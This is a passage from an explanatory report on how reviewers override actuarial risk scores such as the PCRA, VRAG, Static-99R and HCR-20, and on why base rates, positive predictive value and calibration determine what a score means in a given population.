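# Human override of algorithmic risk scores and what reviewers need to know about base rates

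## Risk scores, cutoffs and overrides

Many institutions score people for the risk of a bad outcome and act when the score passes a fixed cutoff. Probation services score people for the risk of a new arrest, banks score applicants for the risk of default, and some welfare agencies score claims for the risk of error or fraud. An actuarial score is a number that a fixed formula produces from listed facts about a person, with no room for judgement in how the facts combine. The cutoff is the score at which the decision changes, for example from approve to refuse. Often a reviewer, who may be a clinician, probation officer, loan officer or benefits caseworker, is entitled to set the result aside. This decision is called an override.

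Institutions allow overrides as a safeguard for cases the formula gets wrong. The safeguard depends on how well reviewers can identify those cases, which is hard without knowing how common the outcome is.

### One case, from the file to the override

US federal probation officers use a score called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). An officer reads a person's file, interviews them and rates them on 15 items. *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2018) lists the items, which include earlier arrests, age, conduct in prison, schooling, recent work, current drug or alcohol problems, the company the person keeps and their attitude to supervision. Some ratings take judgement, especially attitude, and officers must train for 16 hours before using the tool and re-certify every year. A formula sets how much each item counts,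 which the officer cannot change, and produces a total between 0 and 18.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) gives three cutoffs that divide the scale into four levels: low risk (0 to 5 points), low/moderate (6 to 9), moderate (10 to 12) and high (13 or more). If the man scores 9, he is low/moderate, and that level guides how closely officers supervise him and how much treatment they arrange. One more point would have made him moderate, although a man with 10 points differs very little from a man with 9.

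Suppose the officer learns that a former partner has described threats that never led to an arrest. She thinks 9 points understates the danger and asks to move him to moderate. This is an upward override because it raises the risk level, whereas moving him to low would be a downward one. It is also a discretionary override because it rests on her own judgement about one case. Federal policy requires her to write a full justification and get a supervising officer's approval.

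A policy override follows a standing rule for a class of cases. The federal rules name four classes: people convicted of sex offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal histories. An officer may move someone to a different risk level because they belong to one of these classes, again with a supervisor's approval, but does not have to. Because class membership prompts these overrides, they are poor evidence of whether officers can spot exceptional individuals.

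Cohen and colleagues report the case for allowing overrides, which is that a formula cannot always capture what a thorough investigation of one person finds. Some systems do not allow them. Skeem and Monahan, in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2011), cite Virginia's law on sexually violent predators, which specifies both the instrument and the score a person must reach before commitment proceedings can continue. Hart and Logan, in *Formulation of Violence Risk Using Evidence-Based Assessments* (2011), note that evaluators using the Static-99, a ten-item score for men charged with or convicted of sexual offences, are not supposed to change its estimate, even for physical health or completed treatment.

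### Reading a score

The base rate is the share of a defined population in which the outcome occurs within a defined period. Cohen and colleagues followed 259,571 people under federal supervision, and police arrested 18.9% of them for a new offence within 24 months of their first assessment. Counting only violent offences, or stopping after six months, would lower the base rate even though the people and their scores stayed the same.

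The other measures are easiest to explain with an invented example. Of 1,000 people, 100 will have the outcome, and a score with a single cutoff flags some of the 1,000 as high risk.

| | Will have the outcome | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 10%, because 100 of the 1,000 people have the outcome. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the score flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, here 180 of 900, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 60 of 240, or 25%. So three in four flags are false, even though the score correctly classifies most people in both groups. Of the 760 people it doesn't flag, 40, or about 5%, will have the outcome.

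A flagged file belongs in the top row of the table. Sensitivity and the false positive rate describe the columns, and nobody knows yet which column this person belongs in. The reviewer needs the 25%, which depends on the base rate as well as on the score (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation).

Lowering the cutoff would flag more people, which would raise both sensitivity and the false positive rate. To compare scores without choosing a cutoff, researchers measure discrimination, which is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect.

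If the invented score reports only a flag, its AUC comes from comparing a random person from the 100 with a random person from the 900. The chance that only the first is flagged is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The chance of a tie, where both or neither are flagged, is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. By convention, ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

Real instruments do about as well. Skeem and Monahan cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) in which nine tools for predicting violence had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71. The Administrative Office reports AUCs of 0.709 to 0.783 for the PCRA when it was new. But an AUC does not show how many flags are false. Harris explains in *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment* (2006) that researchers like the measure partly because it does not depend on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000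 people were going to have the outcome, the AUC would still be 0.70, and nearly all the flags would be false.

A good AUC also doesn't mean that the probabilities attached to a score are right. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and the rates later observed. An older federal score, the Risk Prediction Index, ran from 0 to 9, and its developers expected about 40% of people with a score of 4 and about 80% of people with a score of 8 to reoffend. If roughly those shares do reoffend, the index is well calibrated. Even then, a reviewer can't tell from a score of 4 whether a particular person is among the 40% who will reoffend or the 60% who won't.

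Suppose the invented score came with probabilities of 50% for everyone flagged and 10% for everyone else. Both are roughly double the observed rates of 25% and about 5%. Across the 1,000 people, they imply 196 outcomes, but only 100 occur. The AUC is still 0.70 because the ranking has not changed, so someone who checked only the AUC would miss the error. A reviewer who took the 50% at face value would treat a one-in-four risk as an even chance. Even a perfect ranking can come with wrong probabilities. If two people get predictions of 90%, eight get 50%, and only the two at 90% have the outcome, the AUC is 1 even though the observed rate among the other eight is zero.

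### From Meehl to structured professional judgement

The earliest known comparison of a formula with professional judgement concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted the favourable ones. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

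Burgess also had forecasts from prison psychiatrists. With a cutoff at ten favourable facts, 51% of the men the tally marked as likely violators violated parole, compared with 30% and 51% for two psychiatrists. (Today these figures would be called positive predictive values.) For men expected to succeed, the tally was right 86% of the time and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the same study a little differently, with three psychiatrists who were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. It adds that the psychiatrists were undecided about a sizeable share of the men, while the tally covered everyone.

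In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts using their own judgment predict better than a formula when both have the same facts about a person. He found about 20 studies and counted only one as a clear win for the experts, and a later correction made that one a tie. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted college freshmen's grades from an interview and a file that included a personality inventory and several aptitude tests. The formula used only an aptitude score and the high school record, but it was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

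Later reviews reached the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl compared the two methods in 136 studies, on topics from medical diagnosis to business failure. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were clearly better in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full analysis of those studies, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10% and found that neither the judges' experience nor the type of task changed the result. The newest review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), covers only offending and only studies that tested both methods directly. It pooled 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgements and found that the tools' total scores predicted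 violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgement did.

Recht thinks the contest between experts and formulas is close to rigged in the formulas' favor. Meehl's question allows only a short list of possible outcomes, gives both sides the same recorded facts and judges them on their average success. On those terms, the best possible prediction for a group of people with identical records depends only on the outcome rate in that group, and statistical formulas find such rates. This fairly explains why formulas win, and suggests that they might not when the expert knows something the record leaves out. But in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had more information than the formula and still seldom beat it, so extra knowledge is evidently not enough by itself.

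Courts and hospitals that had no formula for predicting violence relied on clinicians' judgment. *Risk Assessment for Future Offending* (Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues, 2017) describes studies from the 1970s in which about two-thirds of the people whom clinicians expected to be violent were not. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the US Supreme Court that psychiatrists had no special skill in such predictions, but the Court allowed such testimony anyway.

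Researchers responded with actuarial instruments such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, whose developers wanted it to replace clinical judgement entirely. Others thought this went too far, and Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) list their criticisms in *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*: the formulas may not work for populations other than the one they were developed on, they leave out potentially important factors, they respond poorly to change, and they offer little help in preventing violence.

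Structured professional judgement (SPJ) appeared in the 1990s as the middle course. An assessor rates a set list of risk factors and then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high, without adding up the ratings by formula. The best-known SPJ guide, the HCR-20, has 20 factors, and under its manual a single factor can justify a high rating. According to Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)*, a page from the guide's developers, agencies or researchers in 35 countries have adopted or evaluated the second version.

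Structured professional judgement (SPJ) and overrides are easy to confuse, since both mix rules with discretion. Skeem and Monahan distinguish them by dividing an assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them and producing the final estimate. SPJ sets rules for the first two steps and leaves the rest to the assessor, so there is no score to override. A score with an override has rules for the first three, and the assessor can only adjust the resulting score. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide has rules for all four. In 2011 Skeem and Monahan wrote that little was known about how often clinicians changed actuarial estimates, by how much, or why.

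### Three settings

In forensic assessment, lending and welfare benefits alike, a formula turns recorded facts into a score, the score is compared with a cutoff, and a reviewer may override the result. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether findings from probation offices also apply to banks and benefit agencies, although a few differences between these settings make the comparison harder.

Reviewers differ in their training and in the information they have. A forensic clinician may spend hours with one person, and a probation officer may know someone for years, whereas a loan officer or caseworker may have only a file, with other cases waiting. Credit scores also usually run in the opposite direction from other risk scores, with higher numbers meaning lower risk. In lending, an upward override (toward higher risk) therefore means refusing an applicant whose score was high enough to pass.

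The base rate of the outcome also varies, partly because of the institution's own choices. If the score works, a lender that tightens its cutoff will have fewer defaults among its borrowers. In benefits, the base rate depends on whether the agency counts honest mistakes or only fraud, and whether it counts all claims or only those it selected for checking. Some automated benefit decisions involve no prediction. In Recht's example, a tax credit with an income limit, a program applies a rule to present facts. The reviewer then checks whether the facts and the rule are right, and the relevant base rate is the share of such decisions that are wrong.

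The settings differ most in what reviewers can learn afterwards. People on probation remain in the community, so a new arrest shows up in police records, though an arrest is an imperfect sign of an offence and closer supervision may change what happens. A person detained by a court has little chance to prove a high rating wrong. Lenders see whether their borrowers repay but never see what refused applicants would have done, so an officer who approves people below the cutoff eventually has a record of who repaid, while one who refuses people above it does not. In benefits, a mistake is discovered only if the agency investigates or the claimant appeals, so a caseworker who wrongly confirms a refusal may never hear about the case again.

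## How the base rate changes what a score means

The invented score has a positive predictive value of 25% only when the base rate is 10%. A short formula gives the positive predictive value at any other base rate.

### From the base rate to the positive predictive value

Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Out of N people, bN will have the outcome, and the score flags sbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N will not have it, and the score flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

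PPV = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

With the earlier figures (b = 0.10, s = 0.60, f = 0.20), this is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. If s and f stayed the same, it would be 3% at a base rate of 1% and 75% at a base rate of 50%.

Odds make the role of the base rate easier to see. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Written this way, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

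odds after the flag = (s / f) × odds before the flag

The ratio s / f is the likelihood ratio of a flag, or how many times as likely a flag is for someone who will have the outcome as for someone who will not. Here it is 3, and multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 25% again. The same rule works for an exact score or for something a reviewer learns in an interview.

### Four instruments at different base rates

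In *The key role of base rates*, Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to published results for four instruments. They analysed 102 studies covering 92,720 people. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and the Static-99R, a revision of the Static-99, appeared earlier in this report. The other two are the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which predicts offending of any kind, and the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA), which front-line workers use to screen for repeat violence against a partner.

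Ninety-six of the studies reported usable AUCs, and the median for each instrument was between 0.68 and 0.71. Only 24 studies gave enough detail to pool sensitivity and false positive rates, which left five to seven samples per instrument. The team then modelled the PPV at three base rates: the lowest and highest they found in recent statistics, and the rate in the construction sample, the group whose data the developers used to build the instrument. The table gives each base rate in brackets.

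| Instrument | Median AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV, lowest recent rate | PPV, highest recent rate | PPV, construction sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSI-R (any offence) | 0.681 | 64.1% | 43.1% | 35.5% (27%) | 62.6% (53%) | 50.8% (41%) |
| Static-99R (sexual) | 0.710 | 46.4% | 13.8% | 6.4% (2%) | 33.4% (13%) | 29.4% (11%) |
| ODARA (partner violence) | 0.685 | 81.5% | 39.4% | 23.6% (13%) | 63.8% (46%) | 47.0% (30%) |
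| VRAG (violent) | 0.714 | 61.8% | 30.2% | 23.4% (13%) | 35.2% (21%) | 47.9% (31%) |

The four AUCs are almost the same, yet the PPVs run from 6% to 64%.

In a group of 1,000 men with a reoffending base rate of 2%, the Static-99R flags about 9 of the 20 who will reoffend and about 135 of the 980 who won't, so about 6% of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 13%, it flags about 60 of the 130 who will reoffend and about 120 of the 870 who won't, so about a third of its flags are correct.

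The base rate matters for overrides because it determines how strong a reviewer's extra evidence has to be. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a flagged man is more likely than not to reoffend, and she has evidence the score did not count. At the 13% base rate, his odds of reoffending are about 1 to 2, so he reaches an even chance if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it is twice as probable for a future reoffender as for anyone else. At the 2% base rate, the ratio would have to be nearly 15. Few facts from an interview are that strong. A reviewer who doesn't know which population she is in can't tell whether her evidence is strong enough.

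Weber and colleagues conclude that low scores are often more informative than high ones, since between 91.5% and 98.7% of the men whom the Static-99R did not flag would have no new sexual conviction. These percentages slightly overstate how informative a low score is. Where only 2% reoffend, calling everyone low risk is right 98% of the time, and not being flagged by the Static-99R lowers a man's risk only from 2% to 1.3%.

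The modelled figures are rough. The 2% base rate is rounded from 2.3%, which would give a PPV of 7.3% instead of 6.4%. The pooled sensitivity of the Static-99R could plausibly be from 26% to 69%, and its false positive rate from 3% to 42%. The published range for the lower PPV, 3.2% to 13.3%, pairs the low end of one with the low end of the other, and it would be wider if one estimate were too high and the other too low. Studies of the instrument also used different cutoffs, which some did not report, and up to half had a higher risk of bias. The main result still holds because it follows from the arithmetic, but 6.4% is too uncertain to quote as the PPV of the Static-99R in a particular court.

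The VRAG's construction sample had a base rate of 31%, higher than the rates in recent cohorts, which were 21% in Germany and 13% in Austria. A flag that was right about half the time in the construction sample would be right about a third of the time in the German cohort and a quarter of the time in the Austrian one.

### Why base rates differ

Follow-up length is the simplest reason base rates differ. In the German statistics that Weber and colleagues used, 15.5% of people convicted of assault were reconvicted within three years and 20.8% within six. The increase slows with time. *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism* (Helmus, 2021) cites an analysis of 7,225 men charged with or convicted of sexual offences, in which 9% had reoffended sexually after 5 years, 13% after 10, 18% after 20 and 18.5% after 25.

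The base rate also depends on how the outcome is defined. Among men released from Austrian prisons, the five-year rate of sexual reoffending was 6%, but 4% when the researchers counted only offences involving physical contact. Counting charges gives a higher rate than counting convictions, and neither includes unreported offences. Helmus estimates that roughly 10% of sexual crimes reach the police. The true reoffending rate is therefore higher than the recorded rate, but by an unknown amount. It need not be ten times as high, because someone who offends repeatedly has many chances of being caught. In one set of models that Helmus discusses, a recorded rate of 15% was compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 82%.

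Recorded reoffending rates differ between countries even when the follow-up period and the type of record match. Within one year, police in six German cities recorded new partner violence by 13% of known perpetrators, compared with 46% in Australia's Northern Territory. Differences in policing and behaviour may both contribute to this gap. Other national comparisons mix populations. The Austrian rate of 27% for any reconviction covers everyone convicted or released in a given year, whereas the Dutch rate of 53% covers only people leaving custody, who are usually a higher-risk group.

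Researchers also tend to study people at higher risk, because prisons and intensive treatment programmes keep better files. Helmus reports that the five-year rate of sexual reoffending is about 7% in representative samples, compared with 9% to 13% in reviews that include all kinds of samples.

The base rate also depends on the decade. Recorded crime and reoffending have fallen in many countries, and a ten-year follow-up describes people released more than ten years ago. The VRAG's construction sample included patients admitted to a Canadian maximum-security hospital between 1965 and 1980. Two large American studies of the Static-99R, one of 1,626 men in California and one of 17,455 in Texas, found about half the reoffending that its published norms (the rates its developers attach to each score) predicted. Helmus notes that American records may miss some sexual offences, for example when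 they show only a revoked parole, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

### Correcting a probability for a new population

Many instruments attach a probability to each score, and the developers measured it in their own population. Bayes' rule gives a way to carry it over to another. For people with a given score, the odds of the outcome equal the likelihood ratio of that score times the odds implied by the base rate. If the likelihood ratio is the same in both populations, it cancels when one divides the new odds by the old, and only the base rates remain. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With logit(p) standing for the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), the correction is:

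logit(new p) = logit(old p) + logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate)

The VRAG sorts people into nine groups, and in the construction sample 44% of the sixth group reoffended violently. Where the base rate is 18% instead of the sample's 31%, the adjusted logit is logit(0.44) + logit(0.18) − logit(0.31) = −0.24 − 1.52 + 0.80 = −0.96, which is a probability of 28%. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) gives an equivalent formula for any number of possible outcomes.

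The formula assumes that scores have the same distribution in the new population as in the old one, both among people who will have the outcome and among people who will not. Only the proportions of the two groups may change. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift, and *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) defines it the same way. The PPV calculations above rely on a version of this assumption, because they keep sensitivity and the false positive rate fixed while the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer for doctors, advises readers to treat both measures as stable, but notes that in practice they can vary with how common a disease is.

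A simple example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose that at each of two offices, 10% of people with low scores and 50% of people with high scores reoffend. The first office supervises 800 people with low scores and 200 with high scores, so its base rate is 18%. The second supervises 500 of each, so its base rate is 30%. The correction would raise the estimated risk for a high score at the second office from 50% to 66%, which is wrong because the scores already account for the whole difference between the two populations.

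van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when to expect each pattern. In diagnosis, a disease causes the symptoms that the model reads. If a clinic sees more of the disease, the symptoms of sick and healthy people stay the same, so discrimination holds and calibration fails. In prognosis, the model reads causes, such as age or cholesterol, and predicts a later effect. If a clinic sees older patients, the risk at each age stays the same, so calibration holds and discrimination changes.

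Predicting reoffending is prognosis, which implies that if only the mix of people changes, the probability attached to each score should stay the same and correcting it for the base rate would be a mistake. But that probability does change if police make fewer arrests, treatment improves or a study counts only convictions.

An agency can check which situation it is in by averaging the published probabilities over its own cases. If the average matches the local base rate, as it would in the second office, no correction is needed. If the average is far off, Heiser and colleagues show that it helps to shift the predictions until their average matches the base rate, whatever caused the gap. When the agency knows its base rate exactly, the right kind of shift is guaranteed not to increase the overall prediction error.

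### Predicted and observed rates

Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, tested the VRAG's probabilities in Zurich. Before discharge, they scored 206 men convicted of violent or sexual offences, then followed each for seven years. Their study matched the original on twelve points of design. The AUC was 0.72, as good as usual. The base rate was 18%, and in most groups the reoffending rate was lower than the developers' figure. The "corrected" column in the table uses the formula to adjust the rates from the construction sample, where the base rate was 31%, to a base rate of 18%. No Zurich man fell into the lowest group.

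| VRAG group | Men in Zurich | Rate in construction sample | Corrected rate | Observed in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 22 | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| 4 | 41 | 17% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 41 | 35% | 21% | 15% |
| 6 | 43 | 44% | 28% | 19% |
| 7 | 34 | 55% | 37% | 32% |
| 8 | 8 | 76% | 61% | 50% |
| 9 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 43% |

In five groups (3, 5, 6, 7 and 9), the original rate lay outside the 95% interval around the Zurich rate. After the correction, only group 9's did. Its predicted rate was 100%, which the formula can't change, and that figure came from about nine men in the construction sample. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that, for classifiers in general, overconfident probabilities need to be calibrated first.

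The corrected rates are still too high. They imply about 51 reoffenders in Zurich, down from about 75 with the original rates, but there were 37. The formula assumes that only the proportion of reoffenders changed, which isn't true here. A lower proportion alone would have meant fewer high scores in Zurich, but there were more, with 45% of the men in the top four groups compared with 34% of the construction sample. Shifting the predictions until they add up to 37, as Heiser and colleagues suggest, gives about 14%, 19%, 26% and 48% for groups 5 to 8. These are close to the actual rates partly because the shift uses the Zurich outcomes, so a fair test would need a new set of men.

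Rossegger and colleagues also list earlier results, which allow a rougher check of the formula for group 7. In two samples with a base rate of 48%, 65% and 73% of that group reoffended, and the formula predicts 72%. In a sample with a base rate of 13%, 29% reoffended, as predicted. But in a sample with a base rate of 19%, 80% reoffended, and the formula predicts only 39%. Knowing the base rate evidently removes much of the error in imported probabilities, but not always all of it.

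The largest gap between predicted and actual reoffending comes from Alberta, where Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, studied people whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. The revised guide (VRAG-R) ranked them about as well as it ranks other groups, with an AUC of 0.71 for violence within five years. Its norms predicted about 101 violent reoffenders among the 383 people in the comparison, but only 22 reoffended violently. In the highest-scoring group, the norms predicted that 80% would reoffend, and 5 of 27 people (18.5%) did.

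Part of this gap arises because the Alberta team counted only new convictions, while the norms also count charges and some returns to hospital. The Alberta group's much lower scores, compared with those of the people behind the norms, can't explain the gap, because the norms predicted too much violence at every score level. Correcting for the base rate works well here. The VRAG-R's nine groups are roughly equal in size, which puts the base rate behind its norms at about 33%. Adjusting from that rate to Alberta's lowers the expected number of reoffenders from 101 to about 24.

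An agency that adopts a risk score because of its AUC usually can't look up whether the probabilities printed beside the score hold for people like those it assesses. Fifteen studies of the VRAG-R published since 2013, with 3,932 participants in total, all reported an AUC, but only two reported a standard test of calibration. Weber and colleagues found the same gap in research on the older instruments.

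### Percentile ranks or probabilities

Weber and colleagues advise assessors to interpret a score mainly by its percentile rank (the share of a reference group with lower scores) and to treat expected reoffending rates with caution.

Good evidence supports the advice. Both Zurich and Alberta show that the ranking survives the move from one country to another much better than the probabilities do. Lee and Hanson (2021), in *Updated 5-Year and New 10-Year Sexual Recidivism Rate Norms for Static-99R*, hypothesized that base rates would vary between samples but discrimination would not. Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues (2010), in *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, had already objected that the reoffending rate for a single Static-99 score ranged from low to high depending on the sample, and that the studies behind the norms lacked both representative samples and a uniform measure of the outcome.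 A court that hears "80%" may take it for a measurement of the man in front of it, whereas a rank only compares him with others who were scored.

A rank is also enough for many decisions. If a probation service has treatment places for a tenth of its caseload and wants to give them to the people at highest risk, it only needs to know who is in the top tenth. Helmus thinks a rank is enough for almost all decisions about people convicted of sexual offences.

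The exceptions include some of the most serious decisions. As of 2015, 20 US states and the District of Columbia allowed civil commitment, in which a court detains someone for sexual dangerousness after their sentence ends. Most of these laws imply some absolute level of risk, and Washington state's standard is "more likely than not", or above 50%. Helmus finds it ironic that such a severe restriction of liberty depends on the least reliable number a risk scale provides.

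Reviewers can't answer Washington's question from a rank. In the VRAG-R's top group, 80% of people in the sample behind the norms reoffended violently within five years, compared with 53.9% in a sample of men treated for sexual offending, which Wirove and colleagues cite, and 18.5% in Alberta. If the question were violence within five years, the top group would pass a 50% test in the first two samples but fail it in Alberta.

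The same problem arises outside American statutes, because any cutoff that weighs one kind of error against another implies a probability. Suppose a parole board thinks that releasing a man who reoffends is four times as bad as holding one who would not have. The two expected harms are equal when his risk is 20% (4 × 20% = 1 × 80%), so holding him is the better choice above that. A man flagged by the Static-99R is well above 20% where the base rate is 13% but well below it where the base rate is 2%, even though his percentile could be the same in both places. The same score also has a different percentile depending on the reference group. The top VRAG-R group held 7% of the people in Alberta but about 11% of those behind the norms.

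Weber and colleagues partly concede the point, since they also want every risk statement to address the positive predictive value (PPV), which can't be calculated without a base rate. Helmus shares their doubts about absolute rates but still regards actuarial estimates as the best available, and would want a strong justification for departing from them by more than about 10 percentage points. That margin looks too narrow for high scores. The highest Static-99R scores correspond to a predicted five-year recidivism rate of 53%. If the true American rate at that level is half the predicted rate, as the overall rate was in California and Texas, the estimate is more than 25 points too high.

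It is better to measure the rates locally, as both the Zurich and the Alberta teams favour. The Alberta team fitted an equation to its own data. For a person with a score of 32, which is typical of the top group, the equation gives a 17% risk of a violent conviction within five years. This estimate is imprecise because the equation is based on only 22 reoffenders. Yet even a crude local figure can show whether people in the top group are more likely than not to reoffend, which a percentile cannot. In that group, 5 of 27 people reoffended, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 37%, entirely below 50%.

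## Structured professional judgement compared with actuarial scores

Structured professional judgement (SPJ) produces a summary risk rating of low, moderate or high, so the assessor has no numerical probability to correct for the local base rate. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* cites a survey in which 90% of medium secure psychiatric units in the UK reported using SPJ tools.

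### An assessment with the HCR-20

Version 3 of the HCR-20, published in 2013, has seven steps, which Challinor, Ogundalu and colleagues (2021) describe in *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*. The steps are easiest to follow with an invented patient, a 34-year-old man whom a secure hospital is considering discharging. Three years ago he stabbed his brother while psychotic, and a court found him not criminally responsible. He had assaulted people twice before, both times within weeks of stopping his medication. He has now been well for a year and plans to move in with the same brother.

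The assessor first reads his records, interviews him, and talks to ward staff and the brother. She then rates each of 20 risk factors as present, partially present or absent. Ten concern his past, five the last six months and five the next six months. The table lists the factors from *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* with ratings that would fit this man.

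| | Present | Partially present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical (past problems) | Violence; relationships; employment; major mental disorder; response to treatment or supervision | Other antisocial behaviour; substance use | Personality disorder; traumatic experiences; violent attitudes |
| Clinical (last six months) | | Insight | Violent ideas or intent; symptoms of major mental disorder; instability; response to treatment or supervision |
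| Risk management (next six months) | Living situation | Personal support; response to treatment or supervision; stress and coping | Professional services and plans |

*Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) has a second set of boxes for relevance, which the assessor marks low, moderate or high. A factor is relevant if it helps explain this person's violence or would get in the way of managing it. The man's work record is poor, but nothing connects it with the assaults, so the assessor marks the relevance of employment low. She marks mental disorder, response to treatment and living situation high.

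The fourth step is a formulation, a short explanation of why this person becomes violent. Chevalier (2017), in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk*, quotes the manual's advice to "tell a story about an individual". The formulation here is that he is violent only when ill, and falls ill when he stops his medication, which he does when he feels well and nobody is checking. He then grows suspicious of whoever he lives with.

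From this the assessor works out how violence might happen. In the worst scenario, the man moves in with his brother, stops taking his tablets in the third month and attacks his brother a few weeks later. In a milder one, he smokes cannabis under stress and gets into a fight with a stranger. The assessor then recommends measures to prevent each scenario, such as a monthly injection instead of tablets, weekly visits from a nurse, and supported housing instead of the brother's flat.

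The last step is to make three ratings. She rates him high for future violence because under the current plan he will return to his brother with only tablets to keep him well. She rates him high for serious physical harm because of the stabbing, and low for imminent violence because he is well now.

### The same man scored by formula

An assessor using the VRAG would read the same file but give each item a fixed number of points and add them up. If the total put the man in the sixth group, the published risk of violent reoffending for that group would be 44%. Anyone who scored the items the same way would get the same figure, and a hospital could check it against local reoffending rates.

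The figure would also be the same whether he went to his brother's flat or to supported housing, and whether he took tablets or injections, so the ward can use it to weigh his risk but not to work out how to lower it.

A clinician could also assess him without a list of factors. In this approach, called unstructured judgement, she would decide which facts to consider and how much weight to give each, and a colleague might decide differently.

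Research on SPJ often measures a total score instead of the assessor's final rating. To calculate it from the table, a researcher can count 2 for each factor that is present and 1 for each that is partially present. This man's total is 18 out of 40. In a study of 100 released forensic patients, the average total on Version 2 was 24.7, so his total makes him look fairly safe, although the assessor has just rated him high. The total gives his work record as much weight as his response to treatment.

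A summed score of this kind is an actuarial score built from SPJ items. The HCR-20's developers tell assessors not to use it, but researchers still do. Challinor and colleagues found 191 studies of Version 2, of which 92% used a score and only 21% examined the final risk judgement. Of the 21 studies of Version 3, ten examined the final ratings, one the formulation, and none the scenarios or management plans. Research cited as showing that the HCR-20 predicts violence is therefore usually about the summed score.

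### Tools and unaided judgement

The best evidence that risk tools outperform unaided judgement is the 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which again concerns total scores. Total scores still outperformed unaided judgement after the team accounted for risk of bias in the studies, but this doesn't show that summary ratings do too.

The older evidence for structured methods was much weaker than its reputation. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found nine earlier reviews that favoured structured methods, but none had directly compared risk tools with unaided judgement. Of the 46 studies of unaided judgement in those reviews, two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws in their methods.

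Many of the 46 used a decision, such as whether an institution released someone, as a stand-in for a judgement of risk. A parole board may hold a man because he broke prison rules or has nowhere to live, so if he later stays out of trouble, that does not show that the board misjudged his risk.

The 2021 review also describes a newer dispute over whether amateurs can match a risk score. In 2018 Dressel and Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. But the recruits were told after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right, and practising clinicians seldom get such feedback. In a new study by Lin and colleagues in 2020, the risk tools significantly outperformed people who got no feedback.

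### Summary ratings and scores

In 1998 the developers of the VRAG wrote that actuarial methods were "too good and clinical judgment too poor" to mix the two. If they were right, an assessor's summary rating should predict worse than the sum of the same items, because the assessor's interpretation would add error.

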